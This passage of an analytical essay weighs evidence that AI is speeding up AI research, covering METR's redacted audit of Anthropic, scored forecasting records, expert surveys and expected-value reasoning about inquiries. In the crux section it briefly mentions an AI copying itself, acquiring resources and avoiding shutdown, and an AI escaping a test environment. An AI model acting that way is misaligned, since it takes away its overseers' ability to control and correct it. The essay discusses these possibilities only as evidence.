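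Some of this gap comes from how the time horizon is defined. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap at OpenAI is about threefold. The 80% success standard also matters, because agents that fail one short task in five for mundane reasons get a very short horizon even if they succeed at many long ones. At OpenAI, agents succeed at nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

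A fixed gap would be weak evidence about acceleration anyway. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. By a rule of thumb that Naam cites, the time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index, so real work would lag behind benchmarks by about 25 points. At 14 points a year, that is a delay of less than two years. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, benchmarks will exaggerate both how capable AI is at research and how fast it is improving. A few months of data on a changing mix of tasks can't establish that the gap is growing, but anyone who extrapolates the benchmark trend should address the possibility.

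None of this directly contradicts METR's estimate of Anthropic. An agent that can't be trusted to work alone for an afternoon may still save a researcher hours, especially if the researcher runs several agents and discards the failures. Naam's figures are strong evidence that AI can't yet do research without people, but much weaker evidence against a speed-up that comes mainly from assistance.

### Who controls the evidence

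Anthropic supplied METR's data and decided what METR could publish. At the time, it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, in a sale that NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* described as potentially the largest in history. Investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating, so Anthropic had a financial reason to welcome a finding of faster progress.

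Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a lower number, because its safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and crossing it would suggest that the risks are growing. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

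METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. So in the one case where outsiders can compare the public and private versions, Anthropic made its acceleration sound smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that talk of acceleration is all hype for investors. Anthropic could do this without publishing anything false, by choosing which of two sides to mention.

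The redactions are a more serious problem. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give them.

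METR reached its conclusions before Anthropic's redactions, so the information withheld from the public limits readers' ability to check those conclusions but couldn't have biased them. Missing information could still have biased the conclusions if METR never received it. Anthropic withheld information from METR as too sensitive in what METR describes as a small number of cases, and METR had no independent way to learn about records that nobody mentioned.

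METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it used that right. But it will need Anthropic's cooperation to audit the company again, which is awkward for an auditor. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible and praises OpenAI for its openness. OpenAI does publish more detail, but it selects and analyses the data itself, and no outside auditor has had access comparable to METR's to confirm the data.

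McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. Anthropic's analysis of the same data can't replace an independent check, but it could include some of the figures METR had to leave out.

### What an investigator should ask for

An outside investigator with the power to request documents should ask for evidence that would look different if AI weren't speeding up research. Thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Whoever does the asking, these records would be the most useful:

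- The score of every large model the company has trained since 2023, with the date on which training finished. The list should include unreleased models and failures, and mark versions of the same model, so that nobody can produce a trend by leaving models out.
- Scores on tests that outsiders wrote and kept secret, including open-ended research problems marked by experts. If progress doubled only on tasks with automatic marking, the claim about research is much weaker.
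- The date on which researchers first got each new model for their own work. If AI causes the acceleration, progress should pick up some months after a much better assistant arrives, and more in the teams that use it most.
- Monthly figures for the research spending that Cunningham and colleagues want published, which would also let others test Imas and Garicano's explanation.
- Records of where people still had to step in, for a random sample of research projects that the company didn't pick.
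- A random trial of older and newer models. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial would be less of a problem.
- The complete, unredacted METR report, for a few reviewers whom Anthropic doesn't choose, including at least one who expects the acceleration to fade.
- The same assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a repeat at Anthropic after a year. The investigator should write down beforehand which result would count as a further speed-up, which as a steady pace and which as a return to the old one.

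## Comparing forecasting records and finding what divides the two sides

Getting those documents could take years, but an investigator can already check how well each side has predicted AI. Both sides claim to have done this. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock's charge that the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Scott Alexander says much the same about Steven Pinker's doubts. The passage from Mock lists no predictions, so readers can't check the claim. Much of his complaint is also that the doomers failed to foresee how American politicians would behave, which is a different error from misjudging what AI could do.

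### How to score a record

To score forecasts fairly, the scorer has to set a rule for which predictions to include before looking up what happened. Without such a rule, a collection can leave out successful predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), for example, labels entries either "closed (falsified)" or "open", so it has no category for predictions that came true. The site is useful for finding exact wording and dates, but not for estimating how often such predictions succeed.

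A prediction also needs a date and an event that both sides would recognise. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues quote Elon Musk saying early in 2026 that "we might have" AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Sam Altman writing that in a decade "perhaps" everyone will accomplish more than today's most impactful person. Musk and Altman can take credit if these things happen, and can point out that they only said "might" and "perhaps" if they don't.

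Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One simple way to penalize vagueness is to give every vague prediction 0.25 whatever happens, so that it scores no better than a 50% forecast.

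A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so we need to compare whole records. Pielke (2026) recalls in *Doomsday Friday* that seismologists gave a 95% probability to an earthquake at Parkfield, California, within a set period, and it didn't come. Their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, which is very poor, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on about one in twenty such predictions.

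### The proponents' dates

Herbert Simon's forecasting record is as bad as its reputation. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. His 1965 prediction that machines would do any work a human can do within twenty years also failed. He gave no probabilities, but if we read his confident wording as 90%, each prediction gets a Brier score of 0.81.

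I. J. Good was also wrong in 1965, but less badly. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. If that means 55%, he scores 0.30, only a little worse than a coin toss. The Archive lists both men's forecasts as failures, with no distinction between them.

Vernor Vinge was unusually careful about dates. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for about thirty years, so he gave specific years and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, though almost anyone would have been. He will be wrong about 2030 if that year ends without such an intelligence. His other prediction, that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, is too vague to score because nobody can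 say what having the means would look like without the result.

The dates in Ray Kurzweil's best-known predictions, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, haven't arrived either. But his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil graded the first set himself and counted 127 of 147 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade a sample of the 2009 predictions, they judged fewer than half to be true. A later group of volunteers found most of the 2019 predictions false. The results depend heavily on how generous the grader is, for example when a predicted product exists but hardly anyone uses it, which is a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster do the grading.

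The same warning applies to *AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and becoming superintelligent soon after. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project concluded that progress on quantitative measures was very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had AI agents scoring 85% on a well-known set of programming tasks by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75%. If everything in the scenario took proportionally longer, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen around the spring of 2029.

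This is a respectable result for a detailed forecast, and much better than Simon's. But it covers only the first nine months, which were the easiest to predict and included none of the scenario's extraordinary claims. The forecast could score 65% on those months and still be wrong about the loop taking off.

The title has also caused some confusion about what its authors predicted. Pinker notes that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Suppose someone gives 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and puts 70% on later years. If it doesn't happen in 2027, that person hasn't made a large mistake. But naming a scenario after the modal year predictably leads readers to take that year as the prediction.

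Forecasters could prevent much of this by publishing their usual error along with the date. Pielke describes the 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, when forecasters predicted a record crest of 49 feet. Residents took comfort because they had survived a crest of 48.8 feet before, but the river reached 54 feet. An error of about 10% was normal for such forecasts, but nobody had told the residents.

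AI forecasts should be treated the same way. According to Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026), Tao Lin of Anthropic expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in almost every field around the end of 2027. He said this in November 2026, a little over 13 months before that date. If progress ran at 65% of the pace he expects, reaching that level would take about 21 months, until August 2028. Nobody knows whether Lin's errors resemble those of *AI 2027*, but the calculation shows roughly how far an ordinary error could move his date. He expects mass unemployment much later, so full employment in 2028 wouldn't count against his forecast.

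### The sceptics' doubts

In June 2022, Alexander and Gary Marcus argued about whether making language models bigger would fix their mistakes. Pinker, Scott Aaronson and others joined in. Marcus had collected simple questions that models at the time got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that later models would get such questions right simply because they were larger, but Pinker doubted it.

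Alexander was clearly right in that exchange. GPT-4 could add one trophy to two, and later models could solve far harder problems. Marcus reasonably objected that a company can fix a model's answer to any published question without making the model more intelligent, since the question may appear in the training data. A fair test therefore uses new questions of the same kind, and current models usually answer those correctly too.

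The same argument led Alexander to bet a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Three months later he announced that he had won, but he had to withdraw the claim when readers disputed the images. He did win in 2025, so he was right about the technology, though he had been wrong to rely on his own judgment of the earlier images.

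Alexander cites doubts that Pinker expressed between 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and 2023, when Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. Because Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose these examples, an investigator should also look for times when Pinker's caution was right. But the examples are fair, and they did badly as predictions of what AI would keep failing at.

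One of Pinker's doubts is harder to score. Alexander quotes him as saying in 2023, of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Since then, AI has improved exponentially on METR's time horizon but roughly linearly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score has risen by about the same number of points each year. Pinker didn't say which measure he meant, so he gets 0.25 under the rule for vague predictions, and the result doesn't favor either side.

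To his credit, Pinker has conceded his main forecasting error. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his open letter to Alexander, says he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. It says he also hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly.

In December 2024 Marcus took a real risk of being wrong by betting Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. In 2026 he counted no more than two as done, so for now he is ahead. His broader expectation that AI would stay unreliable has also held up better than his trophy question, since OpenAI's agents still often fail at research tasks that take an afternoon.

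Expert panels' forecasts are easier to check than bloggers' because someone records the numbers in advance. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI made almost four years of expected progress in one.

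The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in a 2022 tournament. It asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics) whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both forecasts were very poor, with Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. The likelihood ratio between the two groups is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, which is moderate evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

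The two sides have therefore made opposite mistakes. Proponents have repeatedly expected machines to transform the world sooner than they did, while sceptics and forecasting panels have underestimated how soon machines would pass particular tests. Both mistakes could continue, with AI beating the panels' benchmark forecasts into the 2030s while the changes Kurzweil and Vinge predicted fail to arrive on time.

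### What a correct forecast is worth

Alexander's success with the trophies bears only indirectly on the Singularity. Suppose GPT-4 had a 20% chance of answering such questions correctly if language models were about to level off, a 90% chance if they were going to improve steadily for decades, and a 95% chance if they were heading for an intelligence explosion. Its correct answers then favour steady improvement over levelling off by 4.5 to 1, but an explosion over steady improvement by only 1.06 to 1. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones will give a similar result, because models get better under both steady improvement and an explosion.

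A long run of correct predictions has the same weakness. Von Foerster's population formula would have looked impressive after thirty years. Pielke calculates that it implied about 5.0 billion people in 1990, and the world had passed 5 billion by 1987.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people with good short-term forecasting records share a particular view of the long term. When it scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, participants more worried about human extinction were about as accurate as those less worried. So adopting the best short-term forecasters' view of the far future doesn't work, because they disagree about it.

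Records still help us judge how much to rely on someone's next forecast of the same kind. If Alexander and Pinker disagreed about whether the next model will be able to do some task, Alexander's record would be a reason to favor his forecast. It wouldn't be much of a reason to accept his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, a subject on which nobody has a record.

### What experts expect now

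Surveys give very different dates for events that sound alike.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour conversation test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
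| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |

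Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. About 1,800 people had answered its first question and about 1,900 its second. The figures for spring 2026 come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, as reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last two figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by the project AI Impacts.

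Newspapers that print "experts expect AGI in 2050" leave out the condition on the panel's dates. The median answer gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of getting there by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't pass 50% until some years later.

Most of the spread comes from definitions. A system can pass a fixed list of tests and still be hopeless at something not on the list. The date for "every occupation" depends on the one AI is slowest to master, which could delay it by decades. Requiring a robot that can assemble a model car adds mechanical problems unrelated to AI research. None of these events is the Singularity, and an intelligence explosion could start before any of them.

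The 69 years between the last two rows need another explanation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be nearly the same. But people picture something different when they read "occupation", perhaps a surgeon or a judge, and answer accordingly. Respondents evidently don't have a firm opinion if rewording the question moves the median from 2047 to 2116. The medians also change between surveys, since AI Impacts got 2060 for the "every task" version a year earlier.

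The spread within a survey is also very wide. For the version of the question with a median of 2047, the combined answers of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027. Someone could therefore cite this survey correctly to say that experts expect human-level AI in the middle of the century or that they think it could arrive next year.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to make the forecast dates earlier, but we can't say by how much. The panels that predicted too late a date for the mathematics Olympiad might be much more accurate about whole professions, where the field's enthusiasts have tended to expect too much.

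In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers about the intelligence explosion itself. They read a short version of the argument and rated how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even". This suggests that many AI researchers don't find the idea ridiculous, though it doesn't show that the argument is right.

### Who gets counted as an expert

In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years above 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the press hardly asked where such claims come from. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is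 being constructed", meaning that journalists treat people inside the industry as experts and present critics separately, as sceptics.

Bender is right that this distorts the count. Suppose 20% of all AI researchers expect superhuman AI within ten years, and they are five times as likely as other researchers to join one of the leading companies because they think the work there matters most. About 56% of the companies' researchers will then expect it, even if nobody has learned anything by working there. A journalist who surveys them will find that most expect superhuman AI within ten years, and may conclude that they know something outsiders don't.

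Employees of AI companies may know something outsiders don't, since they use unreleased models months before anyone else. The companies may also attract people who already believe in the singularity. To separate the two explanations, we could ask new employees for their forecasts on their first day and again two years later. If the forecasts change in the same direction for those who arrived as believers and those who arrived as doubters, working at the company probably taught them something. If the believers already believed when they arrived, we should attribute the number of believers mostly to recruitment.

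Selection effects work against the proponents elsewhere. Philosophers and economists who think the Singularity is nonsense rarely spend a year writing about it, though their one-sentence dismissals still get quoted. Surveys attract people who find the subject interesting, and Metaculus attracts people who like forecasting technology. Superforecasters earned the name on questions that resolve within about a year, where predicting little change is usually wise, but that habit served them badly on the Olympiad question.

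### Twenty-two people look for a crux

Counting how many people hold each view doesn't tell us why they disagree. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a question. It described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

Twenty-two people took part, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group were all specialists in AI or its risks, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the start, the median estimate was 25% among the concerned and 0.1% among the sceptics.

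For eight weeks the participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The institute wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, so that people could learn from them in time. For each candidate question, every participant estimated the chance of a "yes", and how likely they would think the catastrophe was after a "yes" and after a "no". These three numbers can be used to calculate how much that person expects the answer to change their estimate of the catastrophe.

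In a made-up example, an enthusiast gives the Singularity a 40% chance and a sceptic gives it 5%. A good crux for them is whether AI progress will be at least 50% faster two years from now.

| | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 21% | 1% |

In each row, the forecasts after "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is, must average to that person's original forecast. The enthusiast's average is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40, and the sceptic's is 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Either answer would change both people's forecasts and narrow the gap between them, from 35 points to 29 after a "yes" or 24 after a "no". If the sceptic's forecast were 5% after both answers, the question would be useless for persuading the sceptic.

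The real participants found much weaker cruxes. One of the best was whether, by 2030, an organisation such as METR would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 doesn't clearly settle the question, because escaping from one test environment falls far short of surviving unaided.

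Two months of discussion hardly changed anyone's forecast. The concerned group's median fell to 20% and the sceptics' rose to 0.12%. The institute found little sign of stubbornness or ignorance. The participants could explain the other side's arguments, and they didn't disagree much about what AI would do in the next few years. Both groups thought very powerful AI was likely by the end of the century.

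They differed about what happens after that. The sceptics expected change to come more slowly and people to react to it, and they thought killing every human would be extremely difficult. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included very large losses of population or wellbeing as well as extinction, the gap between the groups almost disappeared, from nearly 200 to 1 to medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The groups also disagreed about where the burden of proof lies, which is the old dispute over reference classes.

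The study was small, and neither group was a random sample. Extinction by 2100 is a poor subject for short-term cruxes because so much can happen before then. Anyone investigating the Singularity has a better one in whether AI speeds up AI research, since people who disagree about that expect different things to happen in the next two or three years.

In later surveys, specialists and superforecasters disagree less than they used to, at least about timing. In 2022 the specialists expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. By 2026 the superforecasters on the institute's panel expected AI to outperform professionals slightly earlier than the specialists did. These were different people answering a different question, so we can't say that anyone changed their mind. But sceptics can no longer assume that good generalist forecasters think the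 specialists' dates are too early.

### Pinker and Alexander can't agree on a format

In their 2026 exchange, Pinker and Alexander never got as far as looking for cruxes. Pinker dismissed the kind of debate Alexander had proposed as "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Alexander agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that hadn't been his purpose in proposing one. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and wanted to read it back to him on a stage.

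Pinker and Alexander are cleverer and better informed than most people who argue about AI, but they have written many thousands of words that are hard to score. Their dispute about whether intelligence is a quantity has no date by which it could be settled, and neither does Pinker's 2023 attack on AI-risk reasoning in Marginal Revolution. Alexander has at different times put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three but, as Pinker points out, without saying by when.

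According to Robbins, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". The criticism is partly fair. A forecaster who goes from one in five to one in three has doubled the odds, and should be able to name an observation that is about twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. But someone who calls a scenario "preposterous" instead of giving a number has also made a subjective estimate of its probability, and that estimate is harder to check.

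Robbins, writing as Ayn Rand, observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously. He also favours bets on verifiable predictions, so the two could start by writing down ten such predictions and crossing out every one on which they give similar odds.

An adversarial collaboration doesn't require an institute. Kumar and colleagues, who include students and faculty, wrote their essay on bad arguments as a small one.

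### Questions for the next two years

People who expect AI research to keep speeding itself up and people who expect the effect to fade should already give different answers to the following questions. The deadline is 1 November 2028 unless the table gives an earlier one.

| Question | If the loop is getting stronger | If it is weak or fading |
|---|---|---|
| How many points will the best public score on Epoch AI's index gain in the two years from November 2026? | 40 or more | About 28, the recent pace, or fewer |
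| If METR repeats its study of Anthropic, how fast will progress be compared with the period before October 2025? | At least three times as fast | Twice as fast or less |
| Will OpenAI's agents complete half of the research tasks that would take a person a full week, on a sample that outsiders choose? | Yes | No, and the gap between benchmarks and real work will have grown |
| Will an outside auditor confirm that an AI system developed a better successor with no person choosing the experiments or judging the results? | Yes, or with people needed at only one or two steps | No, and people will still supply most of the main ideas |
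| Will AI manage eight of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage by the end of 2027? | Probably | No |
| Will American output per hour of work grow by more than 4% in the year to mid-2028, about twice its long-run average? | Only if companies adopt AI very quickly | No |

The second and fourth questions are the most informative, because it is hard to see how a fading loop could produce a "yes" to either. Answering them also requires AI companies to give auditors access. If Anthropic refuses a second study, both sides should treat the question as unanswered.

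The fifth question is useful because the two people who bet on it have already agreed on the wording, but some of its tasks have little to do with AI research. The last question tests whether a change in the laboratory reaches the economy. Tao Lin would probably answer no, even though he expects superhuman AI about six months before that question's deadline.

Each participant should write down a probability for every possible answer, and how likely they would then consider the Singularity if that answer proved correct. People tend to leave out the second number. Without it, a sceptic whose forecast for the index is wrong can say that benchmarks never mattered, and an enthusiast whose forecast is wrong can say that the real acceleration starts in 2029.

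## Deciding how much attention an uncertain prospect deserves

Most of those questions won't have answers until 2028, and people have to decide what to do before then. A sceptic has to decide whether to read another long report, a foundation whether to pay for a study, and a government whether to hire inspectors. Each only needs to know whether the Singularity is probable enough to justify the step they are considering, so they don't have to agree on its probability first.

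### When a small chance is enough

In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) lists weaknesses in the case for the singularity but adds that critics who find them compelling could still be wrong. Because so much is at stake, he thinks we have good reason to discuss the risk even if we consider its probability very low.

Homeowners reason like this when they buy a smoke alarm. Let p be the chance that a step does some good, V the value of that good and C the cost of the step. The step is worth taking if

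p × V > C

A low probability can therefore justify a cheap step without justifying an expensive one. If $10 billion is at stake, a 1% chance of saving it justifies spending up to $100 million. That would pay for a lot of research, but it is far less than halting AI development would cost. Müller defends only discussion, which is one of the cheapest steps.

He doesn't say what probability would be too low to justify investigating. If any probability above zero were enough, his argument would also require us to investigate every prophet who threatens us with hell.

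### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to come back tomorrow with $1,000 trillion, which he will make by magic. You put the chance that he can do it at one in a trillion. Your expected gain is one trillionth of $1,000 trillion, or $1,000, so under the formula you should hand over the $10. If you lower the chance to one in a quadrillion, he adds three zeros to his promise, and the expected gain is $1,000 again. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Pascal's wager.

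The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that some people count every future life that extinction would prevent, including simulated lives. The loss is then so large that preventing extinction always takes priority, however unlikely extinction is.

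One reply to the mugger is that bigger promises are harder to believe, so the probability should fall at least as fast as the promise grows. Another is that he may be just as likely to reward people who refuse him, in which case the two possibilities cancel out. But we can't ignore all small probabilities. Aviation regulators expect aircraft makers to keep catastrophic failures to around one in a billion flight hours. Engineers support that figure with tests of real parts, whereas you made up the one in a trillion without any evidence.

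### Measured and invented probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a well-founded probability is the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often large ones happen by extrapolating from them. Data from nuclear weapons tests, together with some physics, show roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has seen such an impact, but others can check each step of the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable behind estimates of human extinction by AI, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

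The AI feedback loop falls somewhere between the asteroid and the mugger.

| | Large asteroid impact | AI feedback loop | Mugger's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Well-understood physics | Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Magic |
| What people have measured | Thousands of small impacts and the effects of large explosions | Some links, such as the recent pace of progress at Anthropic | Nothing |
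| What would change the probability | A survey that finds or rules out objects on a collision course | A second audit, or a trial of older and newer models | Nothing that anyone can check before paying |

We can't calculate the loop's probability as we can an asteroid impact's, because nobody has observed the whole loop running without people. But evidence can raise or lower it, and that evidence doesn't depend on how much is at stake. An estimate of extinction needs further steps, such as people losing control of AI and failing to regain it, and we have much less evidence about those. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable and meaningful than forecasts of extinction, because forecasters can build a record of getting milestones right.

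Two habits help guard against Pascal's mugging, where the claimed stakes are so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify action. We can write down the probability before anyone mentions the stakes, and leave it unchanged when the stakes go up. We can also check whether an inquiry would still be worthwhile with ordinary stakes, leaving out extinction and future generations.

### A $20 million inquiry

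In this example with invented numbers, a government is considering a $20 million inquiry into whether AI is speeding up AI research. The inquiry would have a 2% chance of changing policy, and the change would be worth $10 billion, about the damage from one serious hurricane. The expected gain is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, which is ten times the cost.

The 2% is the product of three probabilities. It assumes a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion is coming, a 50% chance that the inquiry finds convincing signs of it if it is, and a 40% chance that the government then acts on those signs in time. The table shows how much each input has to change, with the others held fixed, before the inquiry is no longer worth its cost.

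| Input | Starting value | Where the answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the inquiry | $20 million | Above $200 million |
| Chance that it changes policy | 2% | Below 0.2% |
| Value of the change | $10 billion | Below $1 billion |
| Chance that an explosion is coming | 10% | Below 1% |
| Chance of a $10 billion policy mistake if no explosion is coming | 0% | Above 2% |

Any one of the first four inputs can be wrong by a factor of almost ten without changing the answer, but smaller errors in several inputs can combine to change it. If the inquiry costs 2.2 times as much as expected, and both its chance of changing policy and the value of that change are 2.2 times smaller, it is no longer worth doing.

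A sceptic who gives an intelligence explosion a 0.1% chance should reject this inquiry, because its expected gain is only $2 million, but should accept one that costs $1 million and is equally likely to succeed.

The last row matters because an inquiry can do harm. It might mistake ordinary progress for an explosion and persuade the government to impose a rule that costs $10 billion and achieves nothing. With a 90% chance that no explosion is coming, and a 2% chance of this mistake if none is, the expected loss is $180 million, which cancels the whole net gain. An inquiry that always recommends action would be much worse than none. But if this inquiry also has a 1% chance of stopping a frightened government from imposing the same useless rule, that adds $100 million to its value and gives sceptics who fear overregulation their own reason to want it.

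The formula also shows when to stop spending. If another $20 million would raise the chance of changing policy only from 2% to 2.1%, its expected benefit would be $10 million, so it shouldn't be spent. But the formula is still vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Counting future generations could raise the value of the change to $10 trillion, which would justify the inquiry even with a 0.0002% chance of changing policy.

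All this treats the 10% as a known number, but people's estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs are this uncertain. Suppose 10%, 1% and 0.1% seem equally plausible. Their average is 3.7%, which gives the inquiry an expected gain of $74 million. At the middle value, 1%, it only breaks even. The average is the right figure for a spending decision because it gives the worst case its proper weight. But Bates's warning still matters, because nine tenths of that average comes from the 10% estimate. Anyone who argues for the inquiry on this basis has to defend that estimate.

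### Scarce attention

Horgan has complained since 2008 that the Singularity distracts scientists and engineers from present problems. He now adds that AI is making several of those problems worse. It uses a lot of energy and water, makes surveillance easier, and has been used in weapons in Ukraine.

Most of this is an argument against racing to build superintelligence, which takes far more money and talent than checking whether it is coming. At $200,000 per researcher, the $20 million inquiry would employ 100 of the world's several million researchers for a year. Horgan's objection would be much stronger if the inquiry took a tenth of the cancer research budget. He also says that smirking at the Singularity is no longer enough and that it has to be "scrutinized and exposed". An inquiry would provide that scrutiny and, if the promises turned out to be hollow, give him better evidence of it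 than the motives of billionaires.

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) calls ethical concern a scarce resource, and thinks we also waste it when we debate incredible futures while real technologies need our attention. Writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, he describes arguments that start with an "if" and end with a "then" that demands immediate attention. They introduce a development as merely possible, then treat it as inevitable. For example, it is true that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some people slide from there to claiming that anyone who questions ageing research today is complicit in murder.

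People who talk about superintelligence often discuss its consequences before asking whether it will happen. They might spend an hour on what rights people should have once machines do all the work before anyone asks whether machines will do all the work. According to Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang warned in November of losing control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans. The figure makes the danger vivid, but it gives us no reason to expect such a machine. To his credit, Wang also urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable.

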